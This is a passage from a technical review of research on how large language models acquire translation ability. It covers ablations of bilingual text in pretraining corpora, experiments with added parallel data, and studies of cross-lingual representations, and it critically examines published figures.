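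These results are weaker evidence than they seem because some of the models scored close to chance to begin with. On German science questions, most with four options, the model trained on everything answered only 22.9% correctly, and a score that low could not fall much. But some scores well above chance also barely changed, such as 68.5% and 68.3% on easier science questions in English. To explain the contrast, Shao and colleagues measured how closely the models' internal representations matched across languages. Without bilingual documents, the match was much worse for single words but almost as good for whole sentences.

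The experiment agrees fairly well with the one on PaLM's corpus. When Briakou and colleagues removed all the bilingual text they had detected, their 1B model lost 59% of its five-shot score for translation into English. The equivalent figure for Shao and colleagues is 49%. The two teams used different filters, and their corpora differed, including a very different share of English in each.

### Adding translations to a mostly English corpus

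In *Just Go Parallel*, Qorib, Li and Ng (2025) added translations to a corpus that had few, rather than removing them. They trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on up to 167 billion tokens of mostly English web text, of which 0.19% was Indonesian and 0.12% Chinese. Without added translations, the models scored between 0.8 and 2.6 BLEU.

The researchers then added 4.5 billion tokens of parallel text in two ways. For one model, they put each sentence next to its translation. For the other, they shuffled the English sentences, so that each Indonesian or Chinese sentence was followed by a random English one. They trained both models on the same sentences for the same amount of time. The table gives BLEU scores with five examples in the prompt.

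| | Nothing added | Translations apart | Translations adjacent |
|---|---|---|---|
| English→Indonesian | 2.6 | 3.3 | 31.8 |
| Indonesian→English | 1.0 | 13.9 | 33.7 |
| English→Chinese | 0.8 | 3.8 | 23.2 |
| Chinese→English | 0.8 | 2.7 | 12.5 |

This is the clearest evidence that translations contribute, because it rules out the explanation that the model benefited only from reading more Indonesian and Chinese. But Qorib and colleagues added far more parallel text than a corpus would normally contain by accident, nearly 3% of the training tokens. They also labelled each sentence with its language, much as a translation prompt does. The experiment therefore shows what a model can learn from translations, but it tells us less about how much PaLM or GPT-3 learned from the ones in their corpora. Each model was also trained only once, although gaps of 20 or 30 points are too large to be due to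 chance.

*OpenSeal* (2026) reports a similar comparison, using an existing language model trained further on English text paired with translations in Southeast Asian languages. Replacing the translations with unrelated text in the same languages lowered the score for translating from English from 31.1 to 22.0, and the score for translating into English from 38.0 to 23.2. The model may already have learned to translate before this training, so this too is evidence only that translations contribute to the ability.

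### Whether the effect shrinks in larger models

Most of these experiments used models with little more than a billion parameters, hundreds of times smaller than GPT-3 or PaLM. The exception is the 8B model, which lost much less translation ability than the 1B model when the translations were removed. Briakou and colleagues concluded that incidental bilingual text has less effect as models get larger. If so, translations might hardly matter for the largest models.

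The paper describes the trend as a fourfold increase in parameters roughly halving the effect of removing translated text, but "fourfold" appears to be a mistake. The 8B model has twice as many layers as the 1B model, and each layer is twice as wide. The number of parameters in a layer grows with the square of its width, so the increase is about 2 × 2² = 8. Among the comparisons for high-resource languages, the halving also fits only five-shot translation into English, where the loss fell from 5.9 points to 3.0. In the zero-shot comparison, it fell from 7.4 to 1.8, about a quarter of its original size.

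The pattern is different for languages with less text. This table shows how many BLEU points each model lost when translating into English after the translations were removed from the training data.

| | 1B, zero-shot | 8B, zero-shot | 1B, five examples | 8B, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 high-resource languages | 7.4 | 1.8 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| 11 medium-resource languages | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
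| 29 low-resource languages | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| All 44 languages | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

Averaged over all 44 languages, the 8B model lost about as many points as the 1B model when translated text was removed. The 1B model could barely translate most of these languages even with all the data, so its scores had little room to fall. As a share of the full score, the average loss fell from 62% for the 1B model to 18% for the 8B model zero-shot, and from 52% to 15% with five examples. By this measure, the 8B model depended less on the translations, but the absolute benefit shrank mainly for languages with plenty of other text.

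Two model sizes are also too few to establish a trend. The results fit an effect that keeps shrinking towards zero, but they also fit one that levels off at 10%. PaLM is more than 60 times larger than the 8B model, so any estimate of the effect in PaLM is a long extrapolation.

The 8B model was also probably under-trained, as Briakou and colleagues acknowledge. Models of both sizes trained on the same 105 billion tokens, or about 105 tokens per parameter for the smaller size and 13 for the larger. This isolates the effect of size, but developers normally train larger models on more text, which also contains more translations. With longer training, the 8B model might have learned more from the translations, or it might have caught up without them.

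Some individual scores also look noisy. The 8B model scored 24.3 on zero-shot translation from Portuguese when trained on all the data and 29.6 when all the detected bilingual text was removed, but bilingual text is unlikely to have made the model five points worse.

Scores can also change sharply during training. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining*, tested an English–French model every 20 billion tokens. It scored higher than a comparison model for the first 60 billion tokens, fell to 0.24 BLEU at 80 billion, and was ahead again at 100 billion. Averages over several languages are more reliable than single scores, but a difference of two or three points between two models is still weak evidence.

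Newer experiments haven't settled the question because they used smaller models. Huang and colleagues used models with 1.3 billion parameters, and Shao and colleagues list the lack of a 7B model as a limitation of their study. The reduced dependence on translated text at 8B is probably real for French or German, but nobody has measured how far the reduction continues.

### Translations that the filters missed

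Models could still translate after translated text was removed from their training data. The 8B model trained without detected translations scored 22.2 zero-shot into English from the high-resource languages, and the models that Shao and colleagues trained without bilingual documents averaged 10.3. Translations may not be necessary for learning to translate, but the filters were imperfect, and the models might have learned from the translations that remained.

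Briakou and colleagues say they aimed to remove most, but not all, of each type of text. A page with a two-word French gloss could stay in the English group, and full translations that LaBSE failed to match stayed in the bilingual group. The first ablation step then enlarged the bilingual group by about half to replace the removed text, which probably gave the model more of these missed translations than before. Shao and colleagues' filter could also let through long articles with a short translated quotation.

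Even a small amount of French left in the training text could matter, as it seems to have done for GPT-2. The English-only 8B model scored 23.1 when translating from French, although its training text was supposed to contain none. If that text contained the same share of French as GPT-2's corpus, one part in 4,000, the model would have trained on about 26 million tokens of it.

Besides leaked text, another possible explanation is the similarity between English and French. They share an alphabet and many words, and the English-only model did much worse on languages in other scripts, scoring 7.4 for Russian and 0.6 for Arabic. Briakou and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at using both the leaked text and the similarities between languages.

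Leakage makes the two models in an ablation more alike, so the measured loss is, if anything, too small. This strengthens the case that translations contribute to translation ability. The evidence that they are sufficient also largely holds, since restoring the parallel documents produced a large gain over whatever had leaked. But because of leakage, these experiments can't show that translations are unnecessary.

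Larger models may still need translated text, even though removing it caused a smaller loss at 8B. They may need fewer translations because they learn more from the few that remain in the data.

Better filters would still leave translations on separate pages. Huang and colleagues trained a model on English web documents and machine translations of them into French, sampling the two versions independently so that a document and its translation would rarely appear together. After about 200 billion tokens, the model averaged 22.4 BLEU over both directions, which suggests that a model can learn to translate without side-by-side translations in its training data.

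This corpus was unusual because all of its French was translated from the same collection of English documents. It also contained far more translated text than the shuffled sentences that Qorib and colleagues used, which may explain why Qorib and colleagues' model did so much worse. Placing documents with their translations still helped. In another run, Huang and colleagues trained a model on documents joined to their translations for 100 billion tokens, then on separate documents for 20 billion more. It scored 34.0, against 19.3 for a model trained only on separate documents for all 120 billion tokens.

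Evidence from models that have finished pretraining can't settle whether translations are necessary either. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) found that further training on monolingual text produced a large part of the improvement that further training on translations did. But they acknowledge that a model may need parallel text during pretraining to develop the multilingual representations that make this possible.

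A stricter ablation could use two languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. A simple program could delete every Latin letter from the Chinese text and every Chinese character from the English text, which would remove even two-word glosses. Separate pages that are translations of each other would remain. To exclude those, researchers would have to search the whole corpus for matching content or choose texts in the two languages that share no content.

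## Which bilingual signals teach translation

The Airbnb listing that Shao and colleagues found describes a Toronto loft in French and then in English. A model could learn from its whole sentences with their translations, its single words with their equivalents, and the presence of two languages a few lines apart. The order of the languages and the point in training at which the model sees the page may matter too. Deleting the page removes all of these at once, so to find out which ones teach translation, researchers have to vary one and hold the others fixed.

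### Sentences, words and mixed text

Fu and colleagues compared the three kinds of bilingual text they had found in mC4: translated sentences, word-level matches and code-switching text. Training a large model from scratch on each would have cost too much, so they took existing models from BLOOM, an open multilingual family, and trained them a little further on one kind of text at a time. Each kind had its own control, a random sample of the same size with the same balance of English and Chinese. The random samples still contained the usual small amount of bilingual text, so the experiment compares a high concentration of bilingual text with a normal one.

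The table gives COMET scores for the 560-million-parameter version of BLOOM, prompted with five examples. Before any further training, the model scored 54.6 when translating into English and 67.9 when translating into Chinese.

| Further training on | Chinese→English | Its random control | English→Chinese | Its random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated sentences | 61.6 | 55.3 | 70.0 | 63.7 |
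| Word-level matches | 60.8 | 57.5 | 72.5 | 68.2 |
| Code-switching text | 59.2 | 58.0 | 69.4 | 69.3 |

Word-level matches gave the best score for translation into Chinese and came within a point of the best for translation into English. Fu and colleagues concluded that these matches are comparable to translated sentences and sometimes better. This could explain why the smaller models trained on PaLM's corpus could still translate after Briakou and colleagues removed the translated sentences. Their search could not find word glosses, so any glosses would have stayed in the training data.

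The controls make the conclusion less certain. Translated sentences beat their control by 6.3 points in both directions, while word-level matches beat theirs by only 3.3 and 4.2. The word-level set was also much larger, with 1.16 million sequences of 1,024 tokens, more than half of them from Chinese pages. The translated-sentence set had about 356,000 sequences, only 432 of them from Chinese pages. Its control was therefore almost entirely English, and training on that control made BLOOM worse at translating into Chinese. Some of the high score for word-level matches probably comes from the additional training on Chinese text. For the same amount of text, translated sentences may well improve translation more, but mC4 has so many more word-level matches that their total contribution could be as large.

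Other measurements are inconclusive. Training on word-level matches gave the best perplexity, but none of the further-trained models clearly improved on the original on InstructScore, a metric that lists and explains translation errors. The 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM's score barely changed for translation into Chinese. Translated sentences raised its score for translation into English from 60.4 to 61.8, while word-level matches lowered it to 58.2 and their control lowered it further, to 56.5. Fu and colleagues suspect that the larger model had already learned most of what it could from this text.

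### The perplexity test

Further training can't show how a model first learns to translate, so Fu and colleagues also trained models with 560 million parameters from scratch on each kind of text. Full training would have taken about 93 days on 32 GPUs, so they stopped much earlier, and the models could not produce meaningful translations. The models trained on the three kinds of bilingual text scored between 36.0 and 39.4 on COMET when translating into English, while shuffled source text submitted as a translation scored 36.2.

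They therefore tested the models without asking them to write anything. They took a human translation y of a sentence x and measured the model's perplexity on y twice, first with y alone and then with y at the end of a translation prompt containing x. If x makes y easier to predict, the model must be getting some information from x. In bits per token, the gain is

gain = log₂ PPL(y) − log₂ PPL(y | x)

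For example, the model trained on word-level matches had a perplexity of 115.7 on the English translations alone and 81.3 with the Chinese source and five examples in the prompt. The gain is log₂(115.7 / 81.3), or about 0.51 bits. A negative gain means that the prompt made the translation harder to predict. Applying the formula to the published perplexities gives these results:

| Trained from scratch on | Chinese→English | Its random control | English→Chinese | Its random control |
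|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated sentences | 0.28 | −0.35 | 1.30 | not published |
| Word-level matches | 0.51 | −0.21 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Code-switching text | 0.06 | −0.24 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

Again, translated sentences and word-level matches both helped, and code-switching text helped little. But the test has a serious weakness, because the two prompts differ in more than the source sentence. The full prompt includes five Chinese news sentences before y, while the other prompt has nothing to indicate that y will be Chinese news. A model could do better on y because those examples make Chinese news more predictable, or because it can copy a name or a number from x, without being able to translate anything else.

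This probably explains the largest number in the table. The model trained on translated sentences had seen very little Chinese, and its perplexity on the Chinese translations alone was 1,304, so almost any hint about the language would have helped it. A fairer test would compare the correct source sentence with an unrelated one in the same language, keeping the rest of the prompt unchanged.

### Why studies disagree about code-switching text

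The weak results for code-switching text agree with the ablation by Shao and colleagues, in which restoring this text closed only 29% of the gap. Much of the apparent conflict between their emphasis on full parallel documents and the importance of word-level matches comes from how the studies sort their text. The table applies the definitions from three studies to the same four kinds of page.

| | Fu and colleagues | Shao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
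|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs with full translations | sentence alignment | parallel | code-switching |
| Dictionary entry | word alignment | parallel | code-switching |
| Article with a few terms translated in brackets | word alignment | code-switching | code-switching |
| Forum conversation in two languages | code-switching | code-switching | code-switching |

Dictionary sites supplied about 15% of the parallel English–French text in Shao and colleagues' corpus. Some of these sites also print translated example sentences, but Fu and colleagues would count a bare entry as word alignment, because they required at least five words for a sentence. The parallel text that restored translation in Shao and colleagues' study therefore included some of what Fu and colleagues call word-level. By contrast, Shao and colleagues would probably file an article with an occasional gloss under code-switching,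 because it has no systematic translation, and text with no translation at all would dilute its glosses there.

Shao and colleagues' measurements of their models' internal representations suggest that translated text mainly helps models match individual words across languages. In a middle layer of the model trained on all the data, 68.7% of words had representations closer to their translation's than to any other candidate's, compared with 55.1% in the model trained without bilingual documents. For whole sentences, the figures were 93.7% and 92.5%. The translations showed the same weakness with words. A model trained without bilingual documents translated "kids" in "He's a hero to his kids and his wife" as the German "Familie" (family), which preserves the general meaning but not the specific word.

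An experiment on English and Finnish is consistent with this. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, trained four models with 1.4 billion parameters in which translation pairs made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the text. On most measures, the representations of the two languages were equally similar in all four models. Every model drew 5% of its text from the same translated collections, so the comparison mostly tests the effect of pairing the sentences. However, the similarity measures used whole sentences and would not reveal a missing word.

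Code-switching text may still help with other multilingual abilities. Wang and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens of English and only 600 million of Chinese. When they replaced every document that mixed the two languages, the model's perplexity on Chinese Wikipedia rose from 40.5 to 66.0. This is a large effect, but perplexity measures how well the model predicts Chinese, and they did not report translation scores. When they tested each kind of mixing separately, sentences followed by their translations, the most useful kind for learning to translate, improved the model's Chinese the least. Sentences that switched into the other language helped more, perhaps because following the text requires understanding both languages.

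### The same sentences, apart and side by side

Qorib and colleagues tried seven arrangements of the Indonesian, Chinese and English sentences they added to a mostly English corpus. The table gives the BLEU scores for prompts with no examples.

| Added text | English→Indonesian | Indonesian→English | English→Chinese | Chinese→English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.49 | 1.52 | 0.80 | 1.30 |
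| Indonesian and Chinese only | 2.38 | 5.92 | 0.81 | 3.72 |
| Translations apart | 1.98 | 14.69 | 1.01 | 4.50 |
| Side by side, at the start | 7.42 | 5.57 | 9.64 | 2.71 |
| Side by side, throughout | 21.95 | 27.48 | 12.08 | 7.40 |
| Side by side, at the end | 35.91 | 35.36 | 9.62 | 10.73 |
| Side by side, at the end, one direction per model | 44.19 | 41.91 | 28.51 | 16.10 |

The third and fifth rows use the same sentences, spread throughout training. The English-to-Indonesian score was 1.98 when sentences and their translations were kept apart and 21.95 when they were side by side. Training on both sentences was almost useless for this direction unless they appeared together.

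The comparison may exaggerate how much it hurts to separate a sentence from its translation. In the third arrangement, a random English sentence followed every Indonesian one, so the model was trained to continue Indonesian with unrelated text. This is nearly the opposite of translating, and ordinary web pages that translate each other don't teach a model to do it. Even so, this model scored 14.69 from Indonesian into English, against 5.92 for the model that received only the Indonesian and Chinese halves. Translations elsewhere in the corpus may have helped, but so could the extra English sentences alone.

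Closeness matters because a mechanism called attention lets a language model use earlier tokens from the same training example when it predicts a word. If a French sentence comes before its English translation, training strengthens the connections between them that made the English easier to predict.

Huang and colleagues measured this in their English–French models, using the first eight sentences of 133 news articles. They gave a model three sentences of the original article, then all eight, and recorded how much easier sentences 4 to 8 of the translation became to predict. They subtracted the effect of lengthening an unrelated article by the same amount, a kind of control that the perplexity test lacked. In the models trained on documents joined to their translations, each token became on average 2.7 to 3.7 times as probable. In the model trained only on the separate documents, it became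 2.1 to 2.4 times as probable.

The benefit came from the matching sentences. Sentences 2 and 3 of the translation, whose originals were already in the prompt, hardly changed. When Huang and colleagues blocked attention from the translated sentences to their originals in the middle third of the network, the predictions got worse, most of all in the models trained on joined documents. The model trained on separate documents also relied on the originals, but less.

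### Words that appear near their translations

Qorib and colleagues also looked for an effect of closeness between words and their translations in naturally occurring text. They listed the Chinese and Indonesian words in two sets of translated sentences, each with its English equivalent. Then they searched the training text of the model trained without added translations to see whether each word ever appeared within the same 2,048 tokens as its equivalent. They also counted how often each word appeared and compared words of similar frequency.

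The model translated words correctly more often if they had appeared near their translations. This is the most direct evidence that incidental word-level text teaches translation, because the text came from an ordinary web corpus that nobody had sorted into types.

It is still only a correlation. The comparison accounts for how common the Chinese or Indonesian word is, but apparently not for how common its English equivalent is. A common English word is more likely to appear within any stretch of 2,048 tokens, and a model is also more likely to write it. That alone could produce some of the difference. The model also translated very poorly, with BLEU scores of about 1 into English, so the result describes early learning. In the nine-language model of Körner and colleagues, counts of this sort explained little about when the model learned each word.

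The translations don't have to be very good. When Qorib and colleagues discarded the pairs that an automatic quality model rated worst, the Indonesian set shrank from 54.1 million pairs to 15.6 million and the Chinese set from 33.9 million to 25 million. With five examples in the prompt, scores fell by 0.3 to 1.4 points in all four directions. With no examples, the score from English to Chinese rose from 9.62 to 24.20, but the other three barely changed. If models can learn from data this noisy, the rough pairs that turn up in web text by accident are probably useful too.

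### One direction at a time

In most of their experiments, Qorib and colleagues put English first in half of the pairs. They also trained four models that each saw only one order at the end of training. The model that read English before Indonesian scored 44.19 when translating from English to Indonesian, but 0.07 in the opposite direction. NLLB, a specialised translation system of similar size, scored about the same from English to Indonesian, at 44.64. The model that read Indonesian first scored 41.91 when translating into English and 0.02 in reverse.

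Five examples in the prompt raised the first reverse score only to 0.14. A model with no added translations scored 1.52, so training in one direction had harmed translation in the other. Qorib and colleagues link this to the reversal curse, the finding that a language model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that require "B is A".

Another explanation is that the model retained some information about the pairs but could no longer use it. The last two billion tokens of translations in its training all had the same form, and its output in the other direction was often nonsense. Brief training on reversed pairs might show whether the information was still there, but the experiment did not include this step.

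The order of the languages in incidental text could affect which direction a model learns better. In the passages OpenAI's researchers published from GPT-2's corpus, the French quotation tends to come before the English explanation, and GPT-2 translated better into English than into French. A few examples can't establish that the order caused this difference, especially since GPT-2 was trained on thousands of times more English than French. Web pages also use the other order, as in the page on the Chinese spring festival that puts Chinese characters after the English name of a custom. A large corpus probably contains enough of both orders for a model to avoid failing as completely as Qorib and colleagues' models did.

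### Early, late or throughout

Qorib and colleagues found that translations helped much less at the start of training than at the end. With the translations at the start, the best version of the model, saved early on, scored 7.42 from English to Indonesian with no examples and 25.41 with five. With the same translations at the end, the scores were 35.91 and 41.51. Later versions of the first model lost the ability to translate after the translations ran out and training continued on ordinary, mostly English text. The researchers attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned before.

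Huang and colleagues found the opposite order better. In their training runs of 120 billion tokens, joined documents followed by separate ones scored 34.0, while the reverse order scored 22.3. For English and Swahili, the scores were 13.2 and 1.5. For French, the difference was smaller in runs of 180 billion tokens, at 35.8 against 33.3.

The disagreement is probably due to the text the models were trained on afterwards. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the later training covered only 20 billion tokens, and half of the text was still French or Swahili. In Qorib and colleagues' experiment, it covered about 160 billion tokens of mostly English text, which did little to reinforce the model's Indonesian or Chinese. Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this explanation in *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*. They trained small models on English, Dutch and Chinese text after using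 another language model to add code-switching to it. This brought the models' internal representations of translated text closer together, and the effect lasted through later training on monolingual documents. Their summary of the results doesn't include translation scores, so the comparison with Qorib and colleagues is only partial.

Incidental translations are normally scattered through the corpus, so they appear throughout training. This resembles the fifth arrangement in Qorib and colleagues' table, which was worse than putting all the translations last but avoided the forgetting.

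### From accident to design

Developers can use these results to deliberately keep sentences with their translations in training data, and some already do. In an early case, BLOOM, the corpus included collections of parallel text, but according to Qorib and colleagues, the training scattered the sentences instead of keeping each with its translation, which they call wasteful.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) did the reverse in *Massively Multilingual Adaptation of Large Language Models Using Bilingual Translation Data*. They trained Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1 further on about 500 languages to build a set of models called EMMA-500. They collected translations in more than 2,500 language pairs, put ten sentence pairs into each training document and labelled every sentence with its language. They also trained versions without the translations for comparison. The table gives average BLEU scores for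 the Llama 3 versions on languages with little text.

| | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 10.5 | 25.5 |
| Further training without the translations | 22.0 | 32.6 |
| Further training with the translations | 26.0 | 36.7 |

Most of the improvement came before translations were added. The version with translations scored four points higher than the one without, but some of that gain may come from longer training, because it trained on 671 billion tokens and the other on 419 billion.

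Other developers have relied mainly on translations. *OpenSeal* describes a Southeast Asian language model built by further training on parallel text. *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) lists the text used to turn open language models into translators. For Danish, it includes 100 million tokens of ordinary text and a billion tokens of Danish paired with English or Chinese. Leino and Tiedemann also cite Google's PaLM 2 and Gemma 3 as models with parallel text in their pretraining corpora. If they are right, Google deliberately added translations to PaLM 2's corpus after finding that PaLM's contained them by accident.

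The supply of such text has also grown. In *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) extracted about 1.1 billion sentence pairs from web crawls, covering English and 28 other European languages. Their approach was much like that of the researchers who searched for incidental translations, but they aimed to produce training data, partly for language models. They also machine-translated English web pages into 36 languages and language variants, producing more than 3 trillion tokens. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) present another collection on this scale, also in 36 languages.

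Translation ability is no longer incidental in models trained on such collections, because the developers chose the translations, and often their format and position too, with the aim of producing good translation. The models' corpora may also contain translations that nobody chose, and we can't tell from testing the finished model how much each kind contributed.

"Incidental" describes the developers' intentions, since the people who wrote bilingual thesis abstracts and technical manuals meant to translate them. Yamada (2026), in *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI*, argues that translators have long supplied AI developers with training data and received neither recognition nor a share of the value. Yamada accepts that language models learn mainly from other text, and much of the argument concerns translations that companies collected deliberately, but it also applies to translations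 collected by accident. PaLM's developers meant to include French text but not the translations in the data, many of which were probably made by people who translated with care.

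## How models translate without translated text

Briakou and colleagues concluded that bilingual text can "partially explain" how their smaller models translate, so a competing explanation is possible. Languages describe the same world in broadly similar ways. "Dog" in English and "chien" in French both appear near words for barking, owners and leads, so a model that learns to predict both languages might encode the two words similarly without ever seeing them together. Translated text would then only strengthen a connection the model had already learned from monolingual text, or teach the model to use it.

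The result would be a shared representation, an internal state of the model that encodes a meaning in much the same way whatever the language. This can explain translation only if monolingual text contains enough information to match two languages, and a model learns that information when it is trained to predict the next token. Research on unsupervised translation had largely established the first condition by the time GPT-2 appeared.

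### Unsupervised translation

Lample, Conneau and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only*, built a translation system from separate collections of sentences in two languages. An encoder turns a sentence into a series of vectors, and a decoder turns vectors back into a sentence. Both languages use the same encoder and decoder, and only the tables that assign a vector to each word differ. If an English sentence and its French translation produce similar vectors, the system can translate by encoding the English and decoding it as French. Three training tasks push it towards this:

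- **Denoising.** A program damages a sentence by dropping about a tenth of its words and moving others by up to three places, and the system learns to restore the original. Without the damage, it would learn only to copy word by word.
- **Back-translation.** The system learns to recover a real sentence from its own rough translation, as described earlier, except that the program damages the translation first.
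- **Adversarial training.** A second network learns to tell from the vectors which language a sentence was in, while the encoder learns to make this impossible.

The system minimises a weighted sum of the three losses, with the weights λ chosen by the researchers:

L = λ₁ L(denoising) + λ₂ L(back-translation) + λ₃ L(adversarial)

Back-translation needs a rough first translation to start from. Lample and colleagues produced one with a word-by-word dictionary, also learned from monolingual text. To learn the dictionary, software assigns each word a vector based on the words that tend to surround it. The vectors of two languages form similar patterns, so a rotation can roughly line them up. As long as the word-by-word translation keeps some of the meaning, denoising makes the next translation a little better, which provides better training data for the next round.

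The researchers chose even the system's settings without reference translations. They had each version of the system translate sentences into the other language and back, and preferred the version whose results came closest to the originals.

On English and French news, the system scored 15.1 BLEU, about as well as a similar system trained on 100,000 translation pairs. At almost the same time, Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation*, combined denoising and back-translation in a system that scored 15.6 from French into English and 10.2 from German into English. Adding a small set of 100,000 translation pairs raised those scores to 21.8 and 15.2.

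Unsupervised translation improved quickly. *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation* (Lample, Ott and colleagues, 2018) reported BLEU scores of 28.1 for English and French and 25.2 for German and English, using a simpler method that relied on a good starting point, language models and repeated back-translation. *An Effective Approach to Unsupervised Machine Translation* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2019) described a system that scored 22.5 from English into German, half a point more than the supervised system that won the WMT competition in 2014.

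Monolingual text therefore contains enough information for a system to learn to translate fairly well, at least between related European languages. But these systems translated throughout their training, and a language model doesn't.

### English and Chinese with every gloss deleted

Fu and colleagues tested whether a language model can connect two languages without that practice. They deleted every Chinese character from English documents and every Latin letter from Chinese ones, then trained a 560-million-parameter model from scratch on the result. As in the stricter ablation suggested earlier, the data could still contain a text and its translation on separate pages.

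The model was too weak to write translations, so the perplexity test was used again. The table gives the gain in bits per token with five examples in the prompt, calculated from the published perplexities.

| | Chinese→English | English→Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| After 4,500 training steps | −0.01 | −0.34 |
| After 7,500 steps | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| After 10,000 steps | −0.31 | 0.43 |
| Digits replaced by number words | not published | −0.07 |
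| Separate layers for each language | not published | −0.25 |

After 10,000 steps, the English source had begun to help the model predict the Chinese translation. The gain was smaller than for the models trained on translated sentences or word-level matches. A Chinese source never helped the model predict the English translation.

Fu and colleagues suspected that digits and symbols served as anchors. "2008" looks the same in English and Chinese, so a model might first learn to match the words around it and then the rest of the vocabulary. When they replaced digits with number words in each language, the gain disappeared. It also disappeared when the two languages passed through separate layers of the network, which suggests that they have to share parameters.

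A simpler explanation for the digit result is that a model can do better on this test just by copying numbers from the source. Replacing the digits would prevent this, whether or not they had served as anchors. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that monolingual text can teach a language model to translate. Training also stopped too early for the experiment to be strong evidence against this.

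### Models that learned one language each

If the similarity of languages is enough to produce matching representations, even models trained separately on different languages should have them. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* tests this with the Goldfish models, which are small language models each trained on one language with its own corpus and vocabulary. The main comparison covers nine languages, or 36 pairs.

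The researchers gave one model a set of sentences and the other model their translations. They then compared the two sets of vectors, X and Y, using centered kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y) / √(HSIC(X, X) × HSIC(Y, Y))

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is high if sentences that are close together in one model are also close together in the other, with 1 being a perfect match. In the last layer, CKA averaged 0.78 for sentences and their translations, but 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the pairs. Related languages matched better, with 0.82 for English and German and 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. More training text also improved the match. Five larger models from different research groups gave similar results, with 0.71 for translations and 0.18 for shuffled pairs.

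A high CKA means that two models arrange meanings in similar patterns, but each may still use its own coordinates. The researchers therefore looked for a matrix W that would map one model's vectors onto the other's:

minimise ‖XW − Y‖², subject to WᵀW = I

The constraint allows W to rotate or reflect the whole arrangement but not stretch it. They fitted W on about 4,000 translated sentences, then applied it to new sentences and searched for the nearest vector in the other model. That vector belonged to the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without W. More flexible mappings did slightly worse.

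The rotation could also carry facts between models. The researchers took the English model's internal state at the word "France" in a sentence about its capital, rotated it, and inserted it into the German model where a German sentence named a different country. This made the German model more likely to answer "Paris." Across all country pairs, the capital of the country in the English sentence became more likely 85% of the time in German and 66% to 85% of the time across five languages. Inserting a state from the same model raised the capital's probability 76% to 98% of the time, and inserting a random vector raised it about half the time. The paper describes the intervention as flipping the prediction, but it counts any rise in the capital's probability as a success, even if the model would still give another answer.

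These results support the idea that languages share enough structure for models to represent them similarly. The training corpora contained very little English, so leaked text is unlikely to explain the similarity. But finding the rotation required translated sentences, and without the rotation, one model's vectors could not be used with the other's. Lample and colleagues built their dictionary by finding such a rotation for word vectors without translations, but the Goldfish study did not test this approach on whole models.

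A single model trained on both languages may not need a separate rotation. Its shared parameters, and the names, numbers and punctuation that appear in both languages, could place the two arrangements in the same coordinates from the start. That would fit Fu and colleagues' result with separate layers, although their experiment was too small to establish it.

### Sentences match better than words

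The ablation by Shao and colleagues allows a more direct comparison because they examined the representations of models trained with and without bilingual documents. The figures reported earlier came from layer 12 of the 24-layer network, and the table adds three other layers. It gives the percentage of 3,000 sentences and 2,000 dictionary words whose closest match was the correct translation.

| Layer | Sentences, all data | Sentences, no bilingual documents | Words, all data | Words, no bilingual documents |
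|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 8.3 |
| 6 | 60.6 | 55.9 | 40.7 | 19.7 |
| 12 | 93.7 | 92.5 | 68.7 | 55.1 |
| 23 | 81.2 | 79.4 | 25.5 | 18.4 |

Removing bilingual documents lowered the word scores by 21 points in layer 6 and 13.6 points in layer 12. The sentence scores fell much less. The paper reports a drop of under 2%, which is true of the later layers but not of layer 6, where it was 4.7 points.

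Monolingual text therefore seems to be enough to align the general meaning of sentences, if not individual words. The Goldfish models fit this pattern too. Their average CKA was 0.78 for whole sentences and 0.38 for individual words in context, which is still far above the 0.03 for shuffled pairs. The sentence and word figures are not strictly comparable, since combining the vectors of a whole sentence smooths out a lot of noise.

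The sentence test may also be too easy. A model can often pick the right sentence out of 3,000 by matching only the topic and a name or two. A sentence about a minister signing an agreement will match its translation even if the model confuses "signed" with "rejected". A model can therefore score well on this test and still translate poorly.

Besides having problems with word alignment, the models without bilingual documents often failed to write in the target language. Shao and colleagues checked 1,000 translations from English into German and found that only 44% were in German, compared with 87% for the model trained on everything. Most of the others were in English. The translations that were in German were also worse, scoring 7.7 BLEU against 17.4. (A caption in the paper gives 18.5 and 25.1 instead, which would make the difference in quality much smaller.) A model may therefore also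 learn from bilingual documents that a text in one language can continue in another, which a shared representation of meaning would not provide.

### Copying comes before translating

Körner and colleagues tracked how shared representations develop during training. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages and saved it 200 times over 37 billion tokens. They then tested each saved version on translating single words, with five examples in the prompt.

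The model learned to copy first. After 9.5 billion tokens, it could repeat a word correctly 94% of the time, but it also copied when it should have translated. When this copying peaked, more than half of its answers were copies of the source word or of an example in the prompt. Copying parts of words helped with related vocabulary but could also cause errors. The model translated the German "irrtümlich" (mistaken) as the French "irréparable" (irreparable), apparently because the two words start with the same letters.

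After around 11 billion tokens of training, the model began to translate words that share no tokens with their translations, such as Chinese words and their English equivalents. Copying can't produce these answers, so the model must have developed some other mechanism. By the end of training, it translated 32% of all test words correctly.

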